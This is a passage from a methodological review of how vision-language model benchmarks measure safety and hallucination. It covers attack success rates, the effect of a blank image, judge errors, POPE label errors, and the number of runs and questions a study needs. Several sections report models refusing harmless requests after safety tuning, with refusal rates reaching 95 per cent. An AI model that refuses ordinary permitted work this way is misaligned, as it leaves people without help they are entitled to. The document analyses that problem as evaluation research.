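By the variance-share formulas, the safety data account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in both sets of scores and the backbone for less than 1 per cent. This doesn't show that backbones hardly matter for safety, because the two backbones are closely related (Vicuna-1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2) and the image scores without safety data are too near 100 to reveal a difference. The first two Vicuna scores also match those the paper gives for the published LLaVA-1.5, so the model behind them may have trained on unfiltered data. In the table,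 VLGuard changes the image score by about 90 points or more with either backbone, so the effect of unrecorded safety data could easily be mistaken for a backbone effect.

The same safety data can also affect models differently. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that VLGuard tuning made InternVL2-8B too cautious and noticeably less helpful, but left LLaVA-1.5-7B's helpfulness intact. The data may interact differently with each model's components. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary samples mixed into the tuning came from LLaVA-1.5's own training set, so only LLaVA had already been trained on them.

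### Attaching a blank image

An image can also change a model's answer without any further training. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent requests to the same models with and without a blank white image. The image was the same for every request, so it contained no information about any of them. They measured attack success on 100 harmful requests and refusals of 100 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

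| Without image → with blank image (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 0 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 1 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 5 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 → 13 | 16 → 13 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 → 81 | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 → 7 | 38 → 37 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 → 2 | 48 → 55 |

The blank image made three of the four commercial models more cautious, made Pixtral-12B much more compliant, and had no significant effect on the remaining three models. A safety benchmark that attaches a filler image to text requests could therefore change how models rank. The filler's colour can also matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on the harmless requests was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one.

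Better recognition can't explain these shifts, because a blank image has nothing to recognise. They don't isolate the encoder's effect either, because attaching a file also changes how the request reaches the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 24 per cent of the harmless requests when a system message told it to respond to the text, and 40 per cent when the message also mentioned an attached file that didn't exist. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran themselves, the image raised refusals by about 30 percentage points, while a similar amount of filler text didn't raise them. Input length therefore wasn't the cause in that model, but other differences between text and image input could be.

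*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) suggests a possible reason why some models become more compliant. The researchers trained a classifier to tell safe from unsafe text instructions using a model's internal activations. When they applied it to instructions with images, it labelled about 70 per cent of the unsafe ones "safe". Adding an image seems to move the activations to where the backbone normally represents harmless requests. This can't be a general rule, because many models became more cautious or didn't change.

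### Failing to see a danger or failing to judge it

When the image matters, a model can give a harmful answer because it doesn't recognise what is in the picture or because it doesn't draw the right conclusion. Replacing the image with an accurate description should help only in the first case. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) found that accurate captions raised safety scores, more for open models than for commercial ones, which suggests that poor recognition caused some of the failures.

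*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found little or no such benefit. Captions improved the results of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by only about 4.75 per cent and didn't improve those of InternVL2.5-8B-MPO or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. According to the paper, the danger in its images often lies in small details that captions leave out. A caption test therefore separates recognition from judgement only if the caption mentions the danger.

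*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classified 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B by hand. In 63 per cent of them, the model responded to the risky element but missed what it meant for safety, for example by giving advice about a gun without treating the subject as dangerous. The other answers ignored the danger in the image. A better encoder seems unlikely to fix most of these failures. The split is approximate, though, because the model may detect a gun without mentioning it.

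### Models that are safe by accident

Poor recognition can also make a model look safe. For *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts whose danger becomes clear only when text and image are combined, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a picture of bleach. People labelled every answer from ten models, counting an answer as safe by accident if it wasn't harmful but didn't recognise the danger, for instance because the model misread the image or asked what the user meant.

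On average, 28.5 per cent of the open models' answers were safe by accident. Three of these models show how this affects a comparison:

| | Unsafe (%) | Safe by accident (%) | Recognised the danger (%) | Unsafe, leaving out accidents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.3 | 53.0 | 40 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 84 | 8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 4.5 | 42.0 | 54 | 8 |

Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM have the same rate of unsafe answers, but MiniCPM recognised the danger twice as often. Idefics3 looks safer than MiniCPM until one leaves out the accidental answers. (The last column, calculated from the published rates, is only a rough correction, because the prompts that a model understands may be easier than the rest.)

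If a model gives harmful answers only to prompts it understands, then

attack success = share of prompts understood × share of those it complies with

Suppose a model understands half the harmful prompts in a test and complies with 10 per cent of those, giving an attack success rate of 5 per cent. With a better encoder, it understands 90 per cent and complies at the same rate, so attack success rises to 9 per cent. The encoder appears to have made the model less safe, although the model is no more likely to comply with a harmful prompt it understands.

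The scoring method can reverse this and make a model with a poor encoder look more dangerous. Zong and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a confused description of the wrong object would count as harmful. One remedy is to record recognition separately, as the human raters do in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026). Even then, the encoder isn't always the cause of an accidental answer. One model in MSTS asked for clarification on 29 per cent of the prompts and often appeared to ignore the image. The connector or the backbone could equally be at fault.

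### Refusing harmless requests

An attack success rate near zero can also mean that a model refuses too many harmless requests. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, it answered none of XSTest's unsafe questions, but it also answered only 41.6 per cent of the safe ones, down from 91.2 per cent. With 5,000 ordinary samples mixed in, it answered 80.8 per cent of the safe questions and 6 per cent of the unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues' safest model, which was trained on VLGuard after its visual fine-tuning, refused 73.2 per cent of harmless questions. The version with VLGuard mixed in refused only 21.2 per cent, but 44.8 per cent of harmful text requests still succeeded.

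Safety tuning can also make newer models refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Rong and colleagues' finding that VLGuard tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals of harmless requests from 21.0 to 95.0 per cent. A comparison of components therefore needs both the attack success rate and the rate of refusing harmless requests. If a backbone swap lowers the first by 10 points and raises the second by 30, the new backbone may simply be refusing more requests overall.

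### Judges that make different mistakes

Most studies leave the decision about what counts as harmful to another language model, and its mistakes may not be the same for every backbone. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of an answer could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. They studied text models, but language backbones also differ in style, so the same could happen when researchers swap them. The measured rate is

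measured attack success = true rate × (1 − share of harmful answers missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

Suppose two backbones each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge never flags a safe answer. If the judge misses 10 per cent of the first backbone's harmful answers and 34 per cent of the second's, their measured compliance rates will be 45 and 33 per cent, a 12-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

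Explaining the benchmark's rules to the judge may not solve this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions.

Safety scores also depend on the cut-off for a successful attack. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), a judge rated answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. In one test, Qwen3-VL-8B got a 5 on 13.2 per cent of requests and a 4 on another 44.0 per cent, so its attack success rate would be 57.2 per cent if a 4 also counted. The paper's training method lowers the rate by 8.8 percentage points when only a 5 counts and by 32.8 points when a 4 counts too.

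Scores differ even more between whole benchmarks. MiniCPM-V-2.6 has an attack success rate of 91.7 per cent on the image benchmarks that Lee and colleagues scored with Llama-Guard, but Röttger and colleagues found only 7.3 per cent of its answers unsafe. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so both figures may be right. Human labels on a sample of answers from every model would show whether a judge is harsher on some backbones than on others.

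### The missing experiment

A brief literature search turned up no study that varies the backbone's safety training, the safety data in visual fine-tuning and the encoder in a full factorial design. Nobody appears to have measured what share of a model's safety scores comes from each component. Lee and colleagues come closest, testing three backbones and several kinds of safety data, but they used the same frozen CLIP encoder throughout.

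There is little evidence about how the encoder affects safety scores. Schlarmann and colleagues found that their robust encoders made practically no difference to how models responded to harmful requests with ordinary images, but all the encoders in that test were versions of CLIP. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested models that combined different encoders with different backbones and found that adversarial images made for one model rarely worked on others.

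The smallest useful design would combine two backbones, two fine-tuning datasets and two encoders, giving eight combinations. The backbones should come from the same pretrained network and differ only in whether they learned to refuse from their instruction data. LLaMA-2-Chat and Tulu-2 would be unsuitable because they differ in much more than safety training. A purely pretrained model would also be a poor choice, since it might fail to follow harmful instructions simply because it can't follow instructions. One fine-tuning dataset could include VLGuard and the other the same number of harmless samples, with both datasets filtered for harmful content. The encoders could be CLIP and SigLIP2, each kept frozen and given its own connector.

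The researchers would test every model on the same requests in several forms, along with harmless counterparts:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Text alone, before and after visual fine-tuning | safety lost in training |
| Text alone and text with a blank image, same model | effect of attaching an image |
| Real image and an accurate description of it, same model | failures of recognition |
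| Safety-tuned and ordinary backbone, after the same fine-tuning | how much of the backbone's safety training survives |
| CLIP and SigLIP2, with the same backbone and data | effect of the encoder |

If the backbone's safety training lowered attack success by 20 points without VLGuard but by only 2 with it, the interaction between backbone and data would be 18 points. A developer who planned to use safety data could then choose a backbone for other reasons. Training another pair of models on unfiltered data would show how much harmful samples add to attack success.

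Lee and colleagues trained one model in about six hours on four H100 processors. Training each of the eight combinations three times would take about six days on the same hardware.

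## Label errors, repeated runs and the number of runs a study needs

Many of the comparisons so far involve differences of 1 or 2 points between models trained only once. Whether such a difference means anything depends on the accuracy of the benchmark's labels, the number of questions, and how much retraining the same model would change its score. POPE is a useful example because researchers have rechecked its labels.

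### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes its answers from COCO's object labels, which contain mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all 500 images and agree on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous.

| POPE's answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most wrong "yes" labels involve similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels mostly involve things the original annotators overlooked, such as a person behind glass.

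Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The new F1 ranking has almost nothing to do with the old one. Calculated from their tables, the rank correlation between the two is 0.005 over all three splits, though it is 0.70 on the adversarial split alone. These are five of the models:

| | Answered yes on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 with corrected labels (rank) |
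|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 49.7% | 89.3 (8) | 91.1 (13) |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 49.0% | 88.8 (10) | 91.1 (11) |

The ranking changed because the wrong labels favoured models that tend to answer yes. About 346 of POPE's 1,500 "yes" labels are wrong or ambiguous. The counts in the paper imply that InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to about 74 per cent of these questions and InternVL2.5-78B to about 46 per cent, and POPE counted all of those answers as correct.

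The three LLaVA-NeXT models have different language backbones, so their scores show how label errors affect a component comparison. Switching from Vicuna to Llama raises F1 by 0.5 points with the original labels but lowers it by 1.3 points with the corrected ones.

### When wrong labels shrink a difference and when they reverse it

Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, and that a model gives the truly correct answer to a share a of the correctly labelled questions and a share b of the wrongly labelled ones. The benchmark marks a true answer to a wrongly labelled question as an error, so

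measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − b)

If each model is equally good on both kinds of question, b equals a, and the formula becomes e + (1 − 2e) × a. The gap between two models is then multiplied by 1 − 2e. In POPE, e averages 5.5 per cent, so a true gap of 2 points would appear as 1.8, and the order of the models would stay the same.

Ambiguous questions can shrink the measured gap between two models further. On the adversarial split, about 84 per cent of the labels are correct, 6 per cent are wrong and the rest are ambiguous. If two models agree with the ambiguous labels equally often, the measured gap is 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78 times the true one. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on making multimodal models faster, reports results consistent with this estimate. Its method scored 1.3 points above a rival on this split with the original labels, which corresponds to a true gap of about 1.7 points.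 With the corrected labels, the lead was 1.6 points in one setting and 1.8 in another.

Label errors bias a comparison when the models differ mostly on the wrongly labelled questions. For example, a model might be 90 per cent accurate on the correctly labelled questions with either of two encoders. On the wrongly labelled ones, it might give the true answer 70 per cent of the time with the first encoder and 40 per cent with the second, because the first can tell a scooter from a motorcycle. If 5.5 per cent of the questions are wrongly labelled, the model's true accuracy is 0.055 × 30 = 1.65 points higher with the first encoder, but its POPE score is 1.65 points lower.

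More questions or more training runs would only make this wrong result look more certain. Safety scores have the same problem when a judge misses more of one backbone's harmful answers than another's.

### Item noise

Even with perfect labels, a finite set of questions gives an imprecise score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that it could have contained. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is

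√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 88 per cent accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.0 percentage point, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 90 per cent. With 3,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.59 points.

POPE's questions aren't independent, because each split asks six questions about every image. A dark or cluttered photograph can cause several errors at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which here means adding up the deviations from the average score within each image before squaring them:

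clustered standard error = √(sum over images of (sum of deviations in that image)²) ÷ n

Suppose a model makes 360 errors on 3,000 questions about 500 images, an accuracy of 88 per cent. The clustered standard error is 0.33 points if 360 images have one error each, and 0.96 points if 120 images have three each. The ordinary formula gives 0.59 in both cases. On three text benchmarks that Miller examined, clustering raised the standard error by factors of 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. Pooling POPE's three splits increases the clustering, because they repeat the same "yes" questions.

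Item noise partly cancels when two models fail on the same questions, as with LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. For right-or-wrong answers, only the questions on which the models disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that a new encoder corrects 150 of the old model's answers and spoils 90, out of 3,000. The gain is 60 questions, or 2.0 points, and its standard error is

√(150 + 90 − 60² ÷ 3,000) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.5 points

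With only the two accuracies, 86 and 88 per cent, a reader would have to treat them as independent and would get a standard error of about 0.9. To combine pairing with clustering, one sums the differences within each image, as with the deviations above. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles such comparisons, but it requires the answer to every question, which papers rarely publish.

The same theory shows how many questions a test needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5 per cent level,

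n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one question) ÷ δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. At 88 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' answers, the variance is 0.106. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes about 920 questions, 2 points about 2,070, and 1 point about 8,300. Yang and colleagues used up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark in their 210-model grid, so on POPE they could reliably detect only gaps of about 3 points or more between individual models, even without run noise.

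### How much do repeated training runs differ?

Papers sometimes report scores over several random seeds without retraining anything. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times on the same questions and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured. The model chose its most probable answer each time, so the scores could hardly have varied. As *VANTAGE-Bench* notes, these repeated runs check reproducibility and can't show whether two models differ.

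Run noise requires training the model again. A brief literature search turned up no such measurement for the complete LLaVA-1.5 recipe. The closest comes from Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, who added a separate layer for image vectors to LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained it on LLaVA's 665,000 instruction samples. They used three seeds for each of two versions:

| Standard deviation over three runs (points) | Version that skips image vectors in most late layers | Version that keeps them |
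|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ScienceQA | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MMBench, English | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| BLINK | 0.5 | 0.6 |

These figures are probably too low for an encoder or backbone swap. Liu and Wu trained only the new layer, about 3 per cent of the model, and a configuration error gave all the runs the same data order. A third version was also meant to be retrained with three seeds, but its training diverged and the averages exclude it. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. By the chi-squared calculation used earlier for three backbones, the true value could be 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, so the estimate of 0.1 for POPE is compatible with a true value of 0.7.

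The standard deviation of 1.7 points on POPE from *LeVLJEPA* is much higher, and studies of other kinds of fine-tuning also mostly find more noise than Liu and Wu did:

- *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on text tasks with three seeds. With LoRA, the standard deviation was 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks. With the paper's own method, scores on a fifth task ranged from 68.4 to 83.2 per cent.
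- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed when fine-tuning a language model, and found that scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar for item noise suggests.
- *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated only the last training stage, and accuracy still ranged from 67.2 to 69.2 per cent.
- *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to detect objects from a few examples. The standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28 per cent of the score.

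None of these is a good substitute for repeating LLaVA's training. A standard deviation of 1 point on POPE is a reasonable assumption for models that train normally, but scores could vary far more if some runs produce models that drift toward answering yes. If one run in 20 lost 15 points and the rest had a standard deviation of 1 point, the overall standard deviation would be 3.4 points.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the variation between runs of a language model by measuring how much the score varies among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which needs no extra training. However, those checkpoints share their starting weights and most of their data order, so a researcher would need some repeated runs to learn whether the estimate is right for visual instruction tuning.

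### A POPE interval that leaves out run noise

Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hallucinations Live*, give intervals for their POPE results, which few hallucination papers do. They studied models that convert images into discrete codes, and tested what happens when they switch off attention in a model's first layer. This raised accuracy by 4.23 points in a model called VILA-U, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.90 to 5.53. In Chameleon it lowered accuracy by 1.37 points, with an interval from −3.30 to +0.53, so the effect there could be zero. (The text describes every interval as at most 3.8 points wide, but one in the table spans 6.2.)

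They used the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They drew 10,000 new samples from the existing questions, allowing repeats, recalculated the effect for each sample, and took the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of results. They drew paired questions rather than whole images, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has several paraphrases of each question and handles the same problem by drawing all of a question's paraphrases together. For POPE, that would mean drawing all of an image's questions together.

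These intervals cover only item noise, which is enough for the VILA-U result because both scores come from the same trained model with one layer on or off. The paper's training experiments are also subject to run noise. In these, Hegde and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.6's connector with one that converts image features to codes, and trained a version for each of four codebook sizes. Switching off first-layer attention changed the share of yes answers by +0.5, +13.4, −71.4 and −22.8 points, from the smallest codebook to the largest. They call the +13.4-point change an unexplained anomaly. The paper lists only one model for each size, so this change could be run noise, and a bootstrap over questions would give it a narrow interval even if it were.

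### Runs needed for a two-by-two grid

Take two encoders and two backbones, with r runs of each combination and a run standard deviation of s. The average of one cell has a variance of s² ÷ r. The encoder's main effect compares the average of 2r runs with the average of the other 2r, so

variance of main effect = s² ÷ 2r + s² ÷ 2r = s² ÷ r

standard error of main effect = s ÷ √r

The difference of differences adds and subtracts all four cell averages, and their variances add up:

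variance of interaction = 4 × s² ÷ r

standard error of interaction = 2s ÷ √r

For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ, the effect has to be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for r gives

runs per cell for a main effect = 7.85 × s² ÷ δ²

runs per cell for an interaction = 31.4 × s² ÷ δ²

| Run standard deviation | Effect | Runs per cell, main effect | Runs per cell, interaction |
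|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 4.7 | 2 | 44 | 174 |

The last row uses a level of run-to-run noise high enough to fully explain the POPE swings between the two Qwen backbones in the 210-model grid. If runs vary that much, a study with an ordinary research budget can't detect a 2-point effect.

These numbers assume that the researchers already know s. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need a stricter threshold. With s = 1, two runs per cell then detect a 2-point main effect about 57 per cent of the time, and reaching 80 per cent takes about three runs per cell. Detecting a 2-point interaction 80 per cent of the time takes nine runs per cell instead of eight. At LLaVA-1.5's 26 hours per model on one eight-GPU machine, the 12 runs for the main effect would take 13 days and the 36 for the interaction would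 take 39 days.

More runs don't reduce item noise, because every model answers the same questions. With s = 1 and eight runs per cell, run noise gives the main effect a standard error of 0.35 points. If item noise contributes 0.6, the total is √(0.35² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.7, and it can't fall below 0.6 no matter how many models the researchers train. Adding questions costs much less than training models, so it makes sense to enlarge the test first.

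### Separating interaction from noise

With several runs per cell, the differences among runs of the same cell measure the noise directly. Here are invented POPE accuracies for three runs of each combination:

| | Backbone X | Backbone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder P | 83, 84, 85 | 84, 85, 86 |
| Encoder Q | 85, 86, 87 | 88, 89, 90 |

The cell averages are 84, 85, 86 and 89, and the grand mean is 86. The sums of squares work as before, but now include each of the 12 runs. The noise term is the sum of squared differences between each run and its cell average, which is 8. It has 12 − 4 = 8 degrees of freedom, the number of runs minus the number of cell averages, so the noise variance is 8 ÷ 8 = 1.

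| | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Share (η²) | Noise-corrected share (ω²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 27 | 1 | 54% | 51% |
| Backbone | 12 | 1 | 24% | 22% |
| Interaction | 3 | 1 | 6% | 4% |
| Noise | 8 | 8 | 16% | 24% |

(Rounding makes the last column add up to 101.) The encoder gains 2 points with backbone X and 4 with backbone Y, so the gains differ by 2 points. The standard error of that difference is 2 × 1 ÷ √3 = 1.15, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.7 to 4.7. The interval includes zero, so the researchers can't tell from these 12 runs whether there is an interaction, but they can estimate how large it might be.

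The last column uses omega squared, which corrects for the fact that noise creates differences between averages even when the components are equally good:

ω² = (SS of the effect − its degrees of freedom × noise variance) ÷ (SS total + noise variance)

For the encoder, this is (27 − 1) ÷ (50 + 1) = 0.51. The total here includes noise. The encoder's share of the variation that would remain without noise is its corrected effect divided by the sum of the three corrected effects, which is 26 ÷ (26 + 11 + 2), or 67 per cent.

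The correction needs a noise estimate, which the 210-model grid doesn't provide. The nine POPE scores worked through earlier, from three encoders and three backbones, show how much depends on it:

| Assumed run standard deviation | Encoder | Backbone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 17% | 67% | 13% |
| 4.7 | 11% | 60% | 2% |

The backbone's share stays large under either assumption because SmolLM2's low scores are much lower than noise would explain, although the always-yes floor still affects them. The interaction could be substantial or close to zero.

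### Putting an interval on a variance share

A bootstrap can also give an interval for ω². The researcher resamples the runs in each cell with replacement, recalculates ω², repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the values. To include item noise, each repetition should also resample the images and use the same resampled set for every model.

Resampling from only three runs makes the intervals too narrow, because three values vary less around their own average than around the true one. One remedy is to pool all the runs' deviations from their cell averages, multiply them by √(r ÷ (r − 1)) for r runs per cell (1.22 for three runs), and add randomly drawn deviations back to the cell averages. This assumes that all cells are equally noisy, so it would be unsuitable if only one backbone has runs that collapse into answering yes.

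For the invented example, an approximate calculation that assumes normally distributed noise gives an interval of about 24 to 78 per cent for the encoder's 51 per cent share. The encoder's average gain is a much more useful estimate, at 3 points with an interval of 1.7 to 4.3. Bootstrapped shares are also unreliable near zero. Each new sample adds noise to averages that are already noisy, so an interaction that doesn't exist tends to get a positive share. It is better to test for an interaction directly, using the difference of differences.

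### Testing many differences at once

At a 5 per cent significance level, an average of one test in 20 gives a false finding when there are no real differences. If five encoders are equally good and a researcher compares all ten pairs, the chance of at least one false finding is nearly 30 per cent. Seventy encoders make 2,415 pairs, and about 120 of those would look significantly different with each backbone even if all the encoders were equally good.

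The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each comparison needs about 1.7 times as many runs. With s = 1, a 2-point main effect takes four runs per cell instead of two, and an interaction takes 14 instead of eight. Researchers can avoid many of these extra runs by choosing one main comparison before they see any scores and treating the rest as suggestions for later experiments.

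Testing on more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because the scores aren't independent. Tiong and colleagues needed only seven factors to describe 29 tasks, so an encoder's wins on eight of 11 benchmarks may amount to only two or three independent wins. All eight could also come from one lucky training run. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when benchmark scores are correlated.

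### More components or more seeds

Suppose that a group can afford 48 runs to compare two encoders. It could use two backbones and repeat each pairing 12 times, or use 24 backbones once each. If the encoder's gain varies between backbones with a standard deviation of τ, and the group uses b backbones chosen at random from those it cares about, then

variance of the average gain = τ² ÷ b + 4s² ÷ total number of runs

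Only the first term depends on how the group divides its budget, and it falls as the number of backbones rises. With s = 1 and τ = 3, the standard errors are:

| Backbones | Runs per pairing | Average gain over all such backbones | Gain with one particular backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

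A group that wants a general conclusion about encoders should therefore use its runs to test more backbones, while a developer committed to one backbone should use them to test more seeds. One run per pairing gives the most precise average but can't separate τ from s, so the group couldn't tell whether the encoder's gain varies between backbones or the runs are just noisy. Two runs per pairing can separate them, and the average is only slightly less precise.

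Running every pairing twice would take a lot of compute in a grid as large as the one by Yang and colleagues, but repeating 20 randomly chosen pairings would add less than 10 per cent to the number of models. If noise is similar and roughly normal across the grid, the run standard deviation estimated from those repeats would probably be between about 0.7 and 1.3 times its true value. The choice has to be random because rerunning only the pairings with suspicious scores would exaggerate the noise.
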